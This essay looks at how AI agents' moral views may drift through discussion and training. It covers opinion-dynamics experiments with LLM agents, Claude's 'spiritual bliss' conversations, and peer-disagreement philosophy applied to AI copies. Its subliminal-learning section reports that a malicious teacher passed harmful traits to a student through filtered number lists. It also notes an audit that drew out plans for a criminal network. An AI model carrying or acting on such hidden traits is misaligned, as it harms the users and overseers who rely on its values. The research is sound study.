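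If the anchors differ, however, neither agent ends up where it would have gone alone. With anchors at 0.9 for A and 0.5 for B, each agent would reach its own anchor by itself, but together A settles at 0.73 and B at 0.67. Both results are far outside the starting range.

Pokharel and Dantu think anchors come from a model's training data and architecture. An anchor might also be the view an agent would reach by reflecting on its own. Perhaps A's first answer was hasty, and 0.8 is what it would conclude after thinking longer. In that case, the discussion only gave A time to think, and someone who holds that each agent can be analyzed alone could accept every number in the table.

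### An experiment with medical diagnoses

Pokharel and Dantu looked for such anchors in groups of three agents running on the same model. Each agent read a list of symptoms, chose the five most likely of 42 diseases, gave each a probability and added a short explanation. In each of five more rounds, every agent read its own last answer and one neighbor's, then answered again. They ran each of ten cases three times on each of three open-weight models, for a total of 90 runs.

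Agents running on Llama 3.1 70B often moved outside the range of their starting estimates. In one run, the probability of COVID, the correct disease, rose from 0.60 to 0.93, which was higher than any of the three agents' starting estimates. In 77% of Llama's runs, at least one agent went more than 10 percentage points above the highest starting estimate for the correct disease, compared with 23% for Qwen3 32B and 27% for gpt-oss-20b.

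Smaller overshoots are weak evidence that discussion leads somewhere new. All three models exceeded the starting range by at least 2 points in about 75% of runs, but random variation alone could produce a similar figure. Each run has three starting probabilities and 15 later ones. If all 18 were random draws from the same distribution, the highest would be a later one five times out of six.

Pokharel and Dantu then tested whether anchors estimated from some runs could predict others. For each case, they fitted the equation to two runs and used it to predict how opinions would change in the third. A score of 1 means the predictions were perfect, and 0 means they were no better than predicting the average change every time.

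| Model | Score for averaging alone | Score with hidden anchors | Cases where anchors predicted best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.05 | 0.44 | 8 of 10 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.10 | 0.08 | 7 of 10 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.13 | −0.94 | 2 of 10 |

The anchor account failed for gpt-oss. It scored 0.61 on the runs used for fitting, about twice the score for averaging, but on new runs it did much worse than predicting the average change. An equation with more adjustable numbers can fit chance features of particular runs that don't recur in new ones. For Qwen, the anchor account predicted best in most cases but did slightly worse than averaging overall. So the good evidence for hidden anchors comes from only one model.

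The estimated pull toward the anchor was about equally strong in all three models, but the anchors typically lay 33 points outside the starting range for Llama and 10 points outside it for the others. Pokharel and Dantu conclude that gpt-oss agents are anchored to their own first opinions, but the evidence for this is weak. The Friedkin-Johnsen model, which assumes this kind of anchoring, scored 0.12 on new runs, no better than plain averaging, and most of what moved the gpt-oss agents remains unexplained.

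Anchors are also hard to locate. The fitting procedure estimates β and the product β × b, then divides the product by β to get the anchor, b. If the product is 0.04, a β of 0.05 puts the anchor at 0.8, while a β of 0.10 puts it at 0.4. Five rounds give little data for telling such values apart. Within single runs, the uncertainty range for β included zero for 46% of Llama's agents and 87% of gpt-oss's, so for many agents the data can't rule out that there was no pull.

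### Moral questions have no answer key

The equation doesn't refer to the correct disease, so researchers could also fit it to views about kind lies, provided the agents express those views as numbers. They could then test in the same way whether the anchors predict new discussions.

The answer key gives little sign that leaving the starting range made the group more accurate. Llama's agents moved the most, but their anchors often pulled them toward the wrong disease. At the end of the discussion, the group favored the correct disease in only 43% of runs, compared with 57% for each of the other two models.

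Nobody can run this check on the kind lie. Suppose A and B start at 0.2 and 0.4 and end up at 0.8. One observer might think the agents have noticed how much the friend needed encouragement, while another might think their training has overridden their better judgment. The equation fits both explanations. Reading what the agents wrote would help. If one of them produced a new consideration, researchers could show it to a copy that hasn't seen the discussion and check whether that copy moves too. Even then, they would learn only that the consideration persuades this model, not that it is a good consideration.

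The size and position of the anchors probably don't carry over to moral questions either. A model learns during training which symptoms go with which diseases, so it has a definite answer to move toward. On moral questions, the people whose writing is in the training data disagree. Developers may also set a moral anchor deliberately, as Anthropic does when it asks Claude not to tell white lies. Researchers would need to measure the anchors separately for each moral question.

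### Errors that build up as opinions are passed on

If every message is slightly distorted in the same direction, agents can drift outside the range of views they started with, even if none of them has an anchor outside that range.

Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, built agents that make such errors visible. Each agent's belief is a number stored outside the language model. When the agent speaks, a language model turns the number into a sentence or two. When another agent listens, a language model reads those sentences and turns them back into a number, e. The listener's belief b then changes to

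b + η(e − b) + ρ(b₀ − b),

where b₀ is its first belief, η is its susceptibility to what it hears, and ρ is the strength of the pull back to its first belief. Because the program records both the speaker's belief and the number that reaches the listener, the researchers can compare the two.

Akbar and colleagues had twenty agents discuss whether the town of Aldenvale should expand its railway or keep its roads. They invented the town so that the models would have no strong opinion about it. On a scale from 0 (keep the roads) to 1 (expand the railway), the agents' first beliefs averaged 0.50. In one condition the agents were extremely easy to persuade, so averaging should have led them to agree on about 0.50.

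| Model | Where the agents agreed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.15 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.01 |

The models distorted beliefs in different ways. The two GPT models made moderate views sound more extreme on both sides, so most of the errors canceled out. Llama made every view sound somewhat more favorable to roads. Claude exaggerated views only on the roads side, where a belief of 0.35 came across as 0.24. The agents believed what they heard and passed it on, and the next message added the same error again.

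The update rule shows how much a small error can grow. Suppose every message arrives 0.01 too low. Each message then pushes beliefs down by η × 0.01, and they keep falling until the pull back to first beliefs equals this push, which happens after a fall of 0.01 × η/ρ. For the most persuadable agents, η/ρ is about 33, so the whole group moves by 0.33. For the most stubborn agents that still respond to messages, the ratio is about 0.1, so a group of them would move by only 0.001. Akbar and colleagues did find that groups containing stubborn agents ended up close to where the Friedkin-Johnsen model predicted, on all four language models.

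GPT-5.4 may have done well partly because the starting views were balanced around the middle. If a model exaggerates in both directions, the errors cancel only when views are balanced this way. In a group that started at an average of 0.6, most messages would be too high, and persuadable agents would presumably drift upward.

Akbar and colleagues had also corrected the models' tendency to read messages overconfidently, using 100 messages scored by a person. The correction applies equally to both sides, so it couldn't remove an error that runs in one direction. The study also can't show whether the error arises in writing or in reading. Finding out would require having one model read what another wrote.

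This is drift in the strict sense. Unlike movement toward a shared anchor, it depends on communication. If B thinks the kind lie was slightly wrong and A reads B's message as firm condemnation, A changes its view because of something B never believed. An analyst who studied A alone would not see the problem, unless A misread its own notes in the same way.

The size of the effect in ordinary groups is uncertain. These agents updated their beliefs with a formula, and the condition with the largest shifts made them almost completely persuadable. A language model that reads a message directly might discount it or ask what its author meant. It also has no stored number that anyone could check the result against.

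### When two copies of Claude talk

The best-known case of AIs ending up somewhere unexpected comes from conversations between copies of one model. Anthropic described them in May 2025 in the system card for Claude Opus 4, which reports the company's tests of the model. Researchers connected two copies, told them they were free to do what they wanted, and gave them almost no other instructions.

In 90–100% of conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and became more and more poetic. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had turned to themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or blank messages. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Across 200 conversations, "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation and "eternal" 54 times.

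Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state, meaning a state that conversations tend to reach from many different starting points. It reports that it did not intentionally train the model to do this. The forum post *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* says that about 100% of open-ended conversations reach this state, but Anthropic gives a figure that high only for the talk of consciousness that comes earlier in the conversations.

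There are at least three explanations. One is that Claude leans toward such themes, and the leaning appears whenever a conversation runs long enough. The pattern would then be a shared anchor, and each copy might reach the same themes alone. The second is feedback. In *Claude Finds God*, an interview with Anthropic's Bowman and Fish, the interviewer described two Claudes converging in "some sort of feedback loop". If each message is 10% more effusive than the one it answers, effusiveness grows 17-fold in 30 messages. The blogger Scott Alexander combined the two ideas in 2025, suggesting that Claude has a slight hippie streak that repeated exchanges amplify. The third explanation is that the copies had no task and no way to stop, so they had to keep producing farewells and thanks after they had run out of things to say.

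Anthropic's other observations help a little in choosing among these explanations. When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually after some philosophy and thanks but before anything spiritual. So having to continue seems to matter, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Claude also entered the state within 50 turns in about 13% of tests in which it had a specific task or role. In one of these tests, an auditor was trying to draw out dangerous behavior, and Claude went from plans for a criminal network to fragments of Buddhist scripture.

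That last result also shows that a free conversation between two copies isn't necessary, which is some evidence for a leaning in the model itself. But the auditor still replied to Claude, so feedback could have contributed there too. Separating the two explanations would require knowing what a single copy writes over the same length when nobody answers.

### How the pattern changed in later models

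Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) compares several generations of Claude. Researchers ran 200 conversations of 30 turns with each model and sorted them by main topic and how they ended.

Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5% of those between copies of Claude Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly discussed the conversation itself. Opus 4.6 most often discussed whether the exchange was a performance. Half of Mythos Preview's conversations centered on uncertainty, typically about its own experience.

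The endings also changed. Claude Opus 4.1 reached spiritual bliss in 32% of conversations, but models from the 4.5 generation onward never did. Conversations between copies of the same model shrank to exchanges of single emoji 66% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 57% for Opus 4.6. With Mythos Preview, 55% ended in coherent but circular discussion of why the conversation couldn't end. In one, the copies wrote a sonnet together, said goodbye and kept sending each other emoji and more goodbyes.

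Every model had the same setup, so the setup alone can't explain why the older models ended in bliss and the newer ones in emoji or endless goodbyes. Something in how Anthropic trained each model must have made a difference. But having no task and no way to stop may explain why the copies run out of purpose in all of these endings. Anthropic notes that some pairs invent a small project, but that this structure fades within a few turns.

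The pattern is harder to follow after April. Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has no section on conversations between copies. Neither does the July card for Claude Opus 5 or the early September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newest card, from November, covers Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found few surprises in its welfare assessment, the part of the Opus 4 card that had described spiritual bliss.

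These results describe the topics and tone of the conversations. Nobody asked the copies a moral question, such as whether a kind lie is permissible, before they began talking and again after 30 turns, so we don't know whether any of their moral judgments changed. The closest thing to a moral conclusion in the Opus 4 card came from a copy that read the transcripts afterward. It said that the conversations served things it valued, such as creativity and connection, and should continue. Without an earlier answer for comparison, this doesn't show that its view had changed.

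The conversations show that two copies of a model can behave together in ways not covered by a description of how the model behaves with users. If something similar happened to moral views, the result could differ from one generation of a model to the next, as the endings of the conversations did.

### Learning from another model's outputs

The effects described so far occur within a conversation, but training on another model's outputs can change a model permanently, even on subjects that don't appear in those outputs.

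Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They made one model, the teacher, favor owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any answer that contained anything other than numbers, then trained a second model, the student, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favorite animal about 12% of the time before this training and about 60% of the time afterward.

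Harmful traits can also be passed on this way. In another experiment, the teacher was a model that had become generally malicious after training on insecure computer code. Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its number lists and trained a student on the rest. The student sometimes gave malicious answers to ordinary questions.

A toy model with two parameters, u and v, shows how this can happen. Suppose the numbers a model writes depend on u + v, while its verdict on kind lies depends on v alone. A and B start as identical copies with both parameters at 0. A developer trains B to approve of kind lies, which raises its v to 1 and so shifts the numbers it writes by 1. The developer then trains A to write the same numbers as B. Raising u helps as much as raising v, so training raises both equally until each is 0.5. A's verdict on kind lies has now moved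 halfway to B's, although A's training data contained only numbers.

The same training would have a different effect on a model whose numbers depended on u − v. That model would match B's numbers by raising u to 0.5 and lowering v to −0.5, and it would come to condemn kind lies more strongly.

Cloud and colleagues found something similar in real models. A teacher's preference generally passed to a student only if both came from the same base model. They also proved that if teacher and student start with the same parameters and the teacher then changes slightly, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs can't move the student's parameters away from the teacher's, whatever those outputs are about.

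The preference did not carry over when Cloud and colleagues put the lists of numbers into a model's context instead of training the model on them. An agent that checks B's messages for bad arguments would therefore find nothing to object to, but its successor could still acquire B's leaning if a developer trained it on those messages.

Later work suggests that the effect is fragile. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025), Simon Schrodi and colleagues traced it to a small number of places in the text where teachers with different preferences would have written different things. Leaving these places out of training removed most of the effect, and rewording the prompts usually suppressed it. Internet text mixes heavily edited outputs from many models with human writing, so it may transmit much less than a clean set of lists from one teacher.

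Neither study measured moral views that a model reaches by weighing reasons, such as a verdict on kind lies. Malicious answers are related to values, but a model can give them without having revised a principle. It is an open question whether a student would inherit the way its teacher weighs honesty against kindness.

Developers train models on other models' outputs. Anthropic's cards for Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 all list synthetic data from other models among the training material, but don't name those models.

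When B influences A through training, the one-agent assumption can still hold for A once training is over. B's influence is already part of A's parameters, so an analyst can study A alone and may correctly find where its reflection ends. But if A's successor learns from B's outputs while B's successor learns from A's, an analyst cannot work out where either successor's reflection ends without knowing something about the other line of models.

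## Whether disagreement is a reason to change a moral view

The models so far describe how agents respond to disagreement but don't address how they should. Suppose that after careful thought, A assigns a probability of 0.2 to the claim that the lie about the friend's project was permissible. B has considered the same arguments just as carefully and assigns it 0.8. Each has explained its reasoning to the other, and neither is convinced. Should A change its view just because B disagrees?

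Philosophers usually ask this about epistemic peers. *A Note Concerning Conciliationism and Self-Defeat* (Littlejohn 2014) describes a peer as someone we know to have our evidence and to be as responsible and intelligent as we are. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2006) uses a different test, under which A should count B as a peer on a question if A thinks they would be equally likely to be mistaken if they disagreed about it. Two people can be peers by Elga's test but not by Littlejohn's. A professional mathematician may reason better than the rest of us but, as Cosker-Rowland (2017) observes in *The epistemology of moral disagreement*, is no more likely to be right about 4 × 12. Elga's test suits A's problem better, because A wants to know how likely B is to be right about this lie.

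Conciliatory views hold that A must move toward a peer's position when the two disagree, while steadfast views allow A to keep its own position in many cases.

### The case for moving

Conciliatory philosophers often start with David Christensen's example of splitting a restaurant bill. *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism* (Vavova, 2014) gives a version in which two friends work out their equal shares in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $49. They have done this many times, and when they disagreed, each was right equally often. Nearly everyone in the debate agrees that both should now be less confident.

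Elga's explanation is the equal weight view, on which A should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as its own. In his main argument, two friends judge a long series of horse races without ever learning the official results. If one of them could reasonably be 70% confident of being right whenever they disagree, then after 100 disagreements that friend should expect to have been right about 70 times and the other about 30. The friend could then conclude that they were the better judge just by noticing disagreements and assuming the other person was usually wrong. Elga calls this absurd, even if the friend really is the better judge.

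The same could happen with moral cases. If A sides with itself in every dispute with B, it will eventually conclude that B has poor moral judgment, and its only evidence will be that B disagreed.

Christensen rules this out with a principle called Independence. When A assesses how reliable B is about the lie, A must set aside its own verdict and the reasoning that led to it. Otherwise A could dismiss any number of experts on the grounds that they had reached the wrong answer.

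Giving equal weight to another person's view doesn't always require moving halfway toward it. If one friend calculates each person's share of a modest dinner as $28 and the other calculates $280, the first may reasonably stay confident. Under Elga's full rule, each person's probability of being right should equal the probability they would have assigned beforehand, given the circumstances in which the disagreement arose. Before doing the sum, the first friend would have expected to be right in any dispute where the other's answer looked insane. But if the second friend finds $28 just as insane, and neither has been right more often in past disputes of that kind, they should give the two answers equal weight.

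### The case for staying put

In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly objects that the equal weight view makes the original arguments irrelevant once people have formed opinions about them. Suppose the arguments about the lie support a probability of 0.2. Then A has assessed them correctly, and B has badly overestimated the case for lying. Under the equal weight view, both should move to 0.5. Kelly agrees that A should move a little, but finds it implausible that A should move as far as B when only B has made a mistake.

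The result looks worse when both are mistaken in the same direction. In another of Kelly's cases, the evidence supports 0.3, but one peer arrives at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. After learning each other's opinions, they both move to the midpoint, 0.8. Neither opinion was reasonable before they met, and neither peer has offered a better argument, yet the equal weight view counts 0.8 as the reasonable opinion for both.

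Kelly still thinks A should take B's disagreement into account. He imagines a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture and shows the proof to one colleague after another. Each independently declares it unsound. The proof is correct, but the mathematician would be unreasonable to remain practically certain that it is. People can misjudge whether they have reasoned well, and a colleague's dissent is evidence that they haven't. On Kelly's "total evidence" view, A should consider both the arguments and what its peers concluded from them. How much each counts depends on the case, and the opinions of enough independent peers can outweigh the arguments almost entirely.

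David Enoch defends steadfastness differently. He denies that A can treat itself as a mere instrument with a certain chance of giving the right reading. A has to judge B's reliability from its own point of view, partly from B's record as A sees it. From that point of view, B has just made a mistake, so A may trust itself more than B unless it has some special reason not to. The weakness of this argument is that A might equally be the one who is mistaken, and then the record as A sees it is misleading. Elga's horse races show what happens if A keeps such a record for long.

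Steadfast agents don't have to be dogmatic. Turnbull and Sampson's *How Rational Level-Splitting Beliefs Can Help You Respond to Moral Disagreement* discusses Peyton, who thinks eating animals is wrong, and Brenna, who thinks it is permissible, partly because their culture accepts it. Peyton can keep her view while believing that the considerations Brenna counts as relevant, taken together, don't support it. Similarly, A could keep condemning the lie while noting that its verdict would change if the friend's feelings mattered as much as B thinks. A would then know what to reconsider if it ever doubted its own list of relevant considerations.

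### Both views as influence weights

In an averaging model, the equal weight view gives A and B a weight of 0.5 each, and both reach 0.5 after one round. In a group of n peers, each peer gets a weight of 1/n.

Even if A gives B's view only a small weight, repeated averaging would still bring their views together, so A wouldn't be steadfast. A steadfast agent needs an anchor, such as the weight that agents in Friedkin and Johnsen's model keep on their initial opinions. If A puts all its weight on that anchor, B has no effect on A, and an analyst can study A alone.

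Kelly's view doesn't supply weights that A could apply mechanically. Suppose that A's opinion is 0.2 and B's is 0.8, that the arguments support 0.2, and that the arguments and both opinions together support 0.35. A should then give B a weight of 0.25, while B should give A a weight of 0.75. But A and B can't tell from their two opinions which of them assessed the arguments correctly. If each assumes that it did, each gives the other a weight of 0.25, and they end up at 0.35 and 0.65.

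Weights only roughly represent even the equal weight view. Elga says that his rule doesn't in general amount to averaging two people's probabilities, because one may regard the other as a peer on some questions and not on others. Two peers who independently reach a probability of 0.6 may also have reason to go higher, but any average of their probabilities would still be 0.6.

The argument for conciliation, like Lehrer's argument for averaging, supports only one round, since B's second answer is no longer independent of A's first. An analyst working out what A ought to believe should therefore hold B fixed at its first answer, even though doing so gave a badly wrong forecast for agents that keep averaging. The analyst needs to find where each agent arrives by itself and compare the two once, without modeling any feedback.

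### From disagreement to moral skepticism

If A must suspend judgment whenever a peer disagrees, it may have few moral views left. As Vavova sets out the argument, the correct response to peer disagreement is to suspend judgment, and there is a lot of peer disagreement about morality, so we should suspend judgment about a lot of morality. The philosopher Kieran Setiya thinks disagreement with peers is more or less routine in ethics. He calls the result a "devastating skepticism" and takes it as a reason to reject conciliation, at least for moral questions.

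This is skepticism about moral knowledge, the view that we can't be confident which of our moral opinions are correct. Unlike Mackie's argument from disagreement, it is compatible with moral facts existing and influencing people.

Cosker-Rowland's figures make the second premise look plausible. When that survey of the debate appeared, Americans were split roughly evenly on abortion, the death penalty and physician-assisted suicide. Among tenured moral philosophers, 35% favored deontology (ethics based on duties), 23% consequentialism (ethics based on outcomes), 12% virtue ethics and 30% something else. On Cosker-Rowland's version of conciliation, one should suspend judgment when peers are about equally confident and split somewhere between 40–60 and 60–40. A single dissenter among twenty diners wouldn't require the others to suspend judgment, because the dissenter would most likely have made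 a mistake.

### Whether moral opponents are peers

Elga accepts conciliation but denies that it leads to suspending judgment on a large scale, because people on opposite sides of a moral dispute rarely count each other as peers. He describes two friends, Ann and Beth, at opposite ends of the political spectrum. They disagree about abortion, whether humans have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some dying infants, and whether rights are central to ethics. Even setting aside her reasoning about abortion, Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so she expects Beth to be wrong about abortion too. A multiplication problem is different, because one can judge a friend's arithmetic without relying on any view about the answer.

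One objection is that Ann is relying on her own answers to those related questions, which Beth also disputes. Perhaps Ann should treat the whole cluster as one big disagreement and set all of it aside. Elga replies that there would then be no fact about what Ann thinks of Beth's moral judgment. Ann might still respect Beth's mathematics or her taste in films, but her opinion about whether such abilities go with good moral judgment is part of what she has set aside. If Ann has no opinion about how reliable Beth is, the equal weight view doesn't determine what she should do.

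Elga's reply gives a reason for something like the limited tolerance in Hegselmann and Krause's model, where agents listen only to those whose views are close to their own. Vallinder and Olsson objected that a distant view is no reason to ignore someone. On Elga's account it can be, if the two parties are also far apart on related questions. But agents that follow this advice will defer mostly to those who already share their outlook, so two groups could remain divided even if every member responds reasonably. Elga insists that people should still listen to opposing arguments with an open mind, and that his view requires much more deference than most people show.

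Vavova develops the reply by comparing two versions of Independence. The stronger version requires A to move toward B's view unless A has a good independent reason to think itself more reliable. The weaker version requires A to move only if it has a good independent reason to think B is at least as reliable. The two versions differ most when we share almost no beliefs with the other person. If someone disagrees with us about everything, moral and nonmoral, we have no independent reason to trust ourselves over them, since every reason we could give is in dispute. The stronger version would therefore make us give up all our beliefs, so Vavova rejects it and adopts the weaker one.

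Disagreement therefore challenges A's view to different degrees. Someone who disagrees with A only about abortion poses the greatest challenge, someone with opposite politics less of one, and a homicidal sociopath hardly any. Setiya objects that if there is no fact about how reliable our opponent is, there should be no fact about what we ought to believe either. Vavova replies that conciliation concerns only one kind of evidence, so when it doesn't determine what A should think, A's other reasons may still settle the question.

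That protects A's belief that torturing people for fun is wrong, but it would equally protect the beliefs of an agent whose training had given it terrible values. Such an agent could find too little common ground with A to judge A's reliability, and so keep its beliefs. Vavova can say that those beliefs were never justified. But A can't tell from the disagreement whether A itself is the agent with terrible values.

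### How much remains in doubt

Vavova grants that some hard cases remain, such as friends who agree about most of morality but not about euthanasia. She thinks we should suspend judgment in those cases because we shouldn't have been very confident to begin with, given that bias is common and the evidence is hard to assess.

Cosker-Rowland thinks that, even after these replies, disagreement casts doubt on more moral beliefs than Elga and Vavova allow. Ann and Beth disagree about many things, but both condemn slavery and killing innocent people for fun. That may be enough common ground for each to regard the other as roughly a peer. Two people might also agree about nearly all of ethics and respect each other's judgment, yet disagree about the moral status of animals, with no deeper principle explaining the difference. Conciliation would then apply to a fundamental belief, the kind Vavova hoped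 to exempt.

This picture seems more realistic for A and B. They differ about the friend's project, but they could easily agree about the hidden diagnosis, promises, theft and cruelty. That agreement would give A plenty of independent evidence that B is a sensible judge.

Others argue that moral beliefs are a special case because nobody should accept a moral view on someone else's word. Someone who did might hold a correct view without understanding why. Cosker-Rowland replies that conciliation asks people to become less confident, not to adopt the other person's view. Admitting doubt may even be the first step toward understanding the question better.

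Another worry is that nobody can identify moral experts. When weather forecasters disagree, people can point to their track records, but there is no comparable record of correct moral verdicts. The philosophers Jason Decker and Daniel Groll point out, however, that if we needed an undisputed way to identify experts, we wouldn't know the age of the Earth either. Young-earth creationists regard their pastors as the experts and can explain away fossils as misleading evidence from God.

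Suspending judgment could also change how A should act. Cosker-Rowland discusses the principle that an act is impermissible if we aren't justified in believing it permissible. A police officer at a shooting range, for example, shouldn't fire if she can't rule out that a cleaner is walking behind the targets. If B's disagreement leaves A unsure whether kind lies are permissible, A should avoid telling them. A can follow this principle only if it is sure that some alternative is permissible. If A also doubts whether blunt honesty is permissible, the principle forbids both, and A would have to find something true and kind to say.

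### When peers reject conciliation

Conciliation faces a problem when people disagree about how to respond to disagreement. The philosopher Brian Weatherson points out that the equal weight view is itself a philosophical position. Because able and well-informed philosophers reject it, the view seems to require its own supporters to lose confidence in it.

The equal weight view can even have contradictory requirements. Suppose it requires A to move from 0.2 to 0.5, halfway to B's 0.8. A third agent, C, is A's peer on questions about method and thinks A should give B a weight of only 0.1, which would move A to 0.26. The equal weight view also requires A to split the difference with C about the weight, so A should give B a weight of 0.3 and move to 0.38. A is then required to move to both 0.5 and 0.38.

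Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, accepts that fully conciliatory views are incoherent for this reason. He defends a partly conciliatory view instead, on which A should move toward opposing views on many subjects but not on how to respond to disagreement. A can then ignore C's view of how to respond to disagreement, move to 0.5 and avoid the contradiction.

The exemption looks like special pleading. The best defense is that other rules need the same exemption. Any rule for forming beliefs that could also recommend following a rival rule may end up requiring A to do two incompatible things. Still, the exemption shows at most that the partly conciliatory view is coherent. A steadfast view is also coherent, so A needs some other reason to prefer one to the other.

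Jonathan Matheson and Littlejohn were still arguing in 2014 about whether conciliationism defeats itself. According to *More hope for conciliationism* (2025), the view has received largely negative attention since its introduction.

### When the peer is a copy

Ann may be unable to say how reliable Beth is, but an AI can be much better placed to judge another AI's reliability. If A and B are copies of one model, with the same instructions and reading material, A has an excellent reason to regard B as a peer, whatever view either takes of the lie. Shared training should therefore make peers easier to recognize, but it should also make their agreement weaker evidence, because B is likely to make the same mistakes as A. Both points are inferences from what philosophers mean by a peer and from the arithmetic of combining judgments, not experimental findings.

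Elga says that a person who disagrees with 99 peers should usually give way to them, and he appeals to an effect associated with the mathematician Condorcet. Suppose eleven judges each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 75% of the time. If the judges are copies that always give the same answer, the majority is right only 60% of the time. Kelly makes this assumption of independence explicit, noting that agreement is weaker evidence the less independently people reached it.

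Real copies are probably somewhere in between. Suppose training gives every copy the same verdict on half of all questions, and the copies judge the other half independently. Each copy is right 60% of the time on both kinds of question, and A can't tell which kind it is facing.

| What the copies say | Chance the majority is right, if always independent | Chance the majority is right, if half the questions have a shared verdict |
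|---|---|---|
| Two copies agree | 69% | 63% |
| Eight of eleven agree | 88% | 88% |
| All eleven agree | 99% | 60% |

When copies of an AI share some of their verdicts because of their training, a unanimous vote is weaker evidence than an eight-to-three majority. Eleven independent judges would all agree on only about one question in 270, so when eleven copies agree, it is almost certainly because of their shared training. A split vote shows that they judged separately. A developer who asks eleven copies whether a kind lie is permissible and gets the same answer from all of them therefore learns little more than they would from asking one.

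Disagreement is just as strong a reason for doubt when the AIs are copies. If A and B give opposite verdicts, each has a 50% chance of being right, whether or not they share verdicts on other questions. In the mixed case, A's confidence rises from 60% to only 63% if B agrees, but falls to 50% if B disagrees.

*Conciliating to Avoid Moral Scepticism* argues that agreement deserves as much attention as disagreement, so people who lose confidence when peers disagree may regain it when peers agree. But the paper also observes that a response matters more when we didn't expect it. A has every reason to expect a copy to agree, so the copy's agreement gives A little reason to become more confident. The paper also distinguishes agreement that supplies a new reason from agreement that supports one's reading of a reason one already has. Copies that cite the same argument can offer at most the second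 kind of support, and little of it if they misread arguments in the same way.

When copies of a model disagree despite having the same evidence, the cause is probably something else, such as chance in how the model generates text or the order in which each copy considered the cases. Each copy then has good reason to doubt that its own verdict reflects the arguments.

Agreement between models from different developers should count for more if their training differs, though training on much of the same internet text limits their independence. But A has less reason to regard these models as peers on moral questions. High scores in mathematics or medicine wouldn't show that they are, because, as Cosker-Rowland notes in reply to Setiya, reliability about nonmoral matters is no evidence of reliability about morality.

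### Which response helps a group

A response to disagreement that is reasonable for one agent could still be bad for the group. In 2010 the philosopher Igor Douven tested this with a version of the Hegselmann-Krause model in which agents receive imprecise evidence about the true answer. *Truth Approximation, Social Epistemology, and Opinion Dynamics* (Douven and Kelp, 2011) illustrates the result with two groups of 25 agents. In each round, conciliatory agents averaged the opinions within 0.1 of their own, then gave that average a weight of 0.9 and the new evidence a weight of 0.1. Steadfast agents ignored one another and gave equal weight to their own previous opinion and the new evidence. The evidence could be off by up to 0.2 in either direction.

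The steadfast agents got fairly close to the truth faster, while the conciliatory agents eventually got closer. Douven concludes that there is no general answer to how peers should respond to disagreement, because it depends on whether speed or accuracy matters more.

However, the conciliatory agents differed from the steadfast ones in two ways. They listened to others, and they gave new evidence only a fifth as much weight. The calculated long-run error is typically about 0.067 for the steadfast agents and 0.012 for the conciliatory ones. An agent that listened to nobody but gave new evidence the same weight as the conciliatory agents, 0.1, would have a typical error of 0.026, so much of the gain in accuracy comes from caution about noisy evidence. That solitary agent would also be slow, closing only a tenth of the distance to the truth per round on average, so listening to others doesn't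 explain the delay.

Justin, Šešelja and colleagues also criticize these weights in *The Mix Matters* and object that Douven's agents can't choose what to investigate. In their own model, agents compare two options with success rates of 50.1% and 50.0%. In every round, each agent tests one option 1,000 times and shares the results. Everyone then updates on all the data, shares opinions about both options and responds to any disagreement. Steadfast agents ignore the others' opinions but still use their data. One kind of conciliatory agent adopts the group's average opinion. Another keeps its opinion but holds it less firmly, so new data can change it more easily.

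The "mix" in the title combines a rule for responding to disagreement with a rule for choosing what to test. Every member of a group follows the same combination, so the study doesn't show what happens when steadfast and conciliatory agents work together. Justin and colleagues ran each combination 1,000 times, for 10,000 rounds, in groups of three to twelve.

When agents always tested the option they currently thought better, steadfast groups settled on the right one significantly more often than conciliatory groups. Early bad luck can make the better option look worse. Conciliatory agents then all come to think it is worse and stop testing it, so they never collect the data that would correct them. In a steadfast group, someone is more likely to keep testing it.

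The steadfast agents' advantage disappeared when agents tested the other option just 0.5% of the time. It remained when agents switched only after the other option had looked better for ten rounds in a row. When they waited for 50 rounds, the advantage nearly disappeared. Ten steadfast agents then settled on the right option in 95.7% of runs, and ten conciliatory agents did so in 93.1%.

Continued investigation of both options protected the groups, and disagreement was only one way to keep that going. A could therefore concede that B may be right about the kind lie and still look for arguments against B's view. Douven and Kelp recommend something similar for individuals. They think a peer's disagreement always obliges people to recheck their evidence and arguments, but doesn't always oblige them to split the difference.

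### What would settle the dispute for moral questions

Both sets of simulations assume a truth that doesn't depend on what anyone believes and that keeps producing evidence. Douven's agents receive signals scattered around the correct value. The agents in *The Mix Matters* can test an option again and see whether it works. If people told the kind lie 1,000 times, they could count how often the friend was hurt or wasted more time, but not how often the lie was permissible. A and B might agree on those counts and still disagree about the lie.

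Moral reflection might produce evidence in another way, for instance if careful judgments about cases are right more often than not. Many independent judgments could then serve the same purpose as repeated tests, and the simulations would be relevant. If moral judgments carry no information about any moral truth, discussion doesn't make a group more accurate, whether or not its members end up agreeing.

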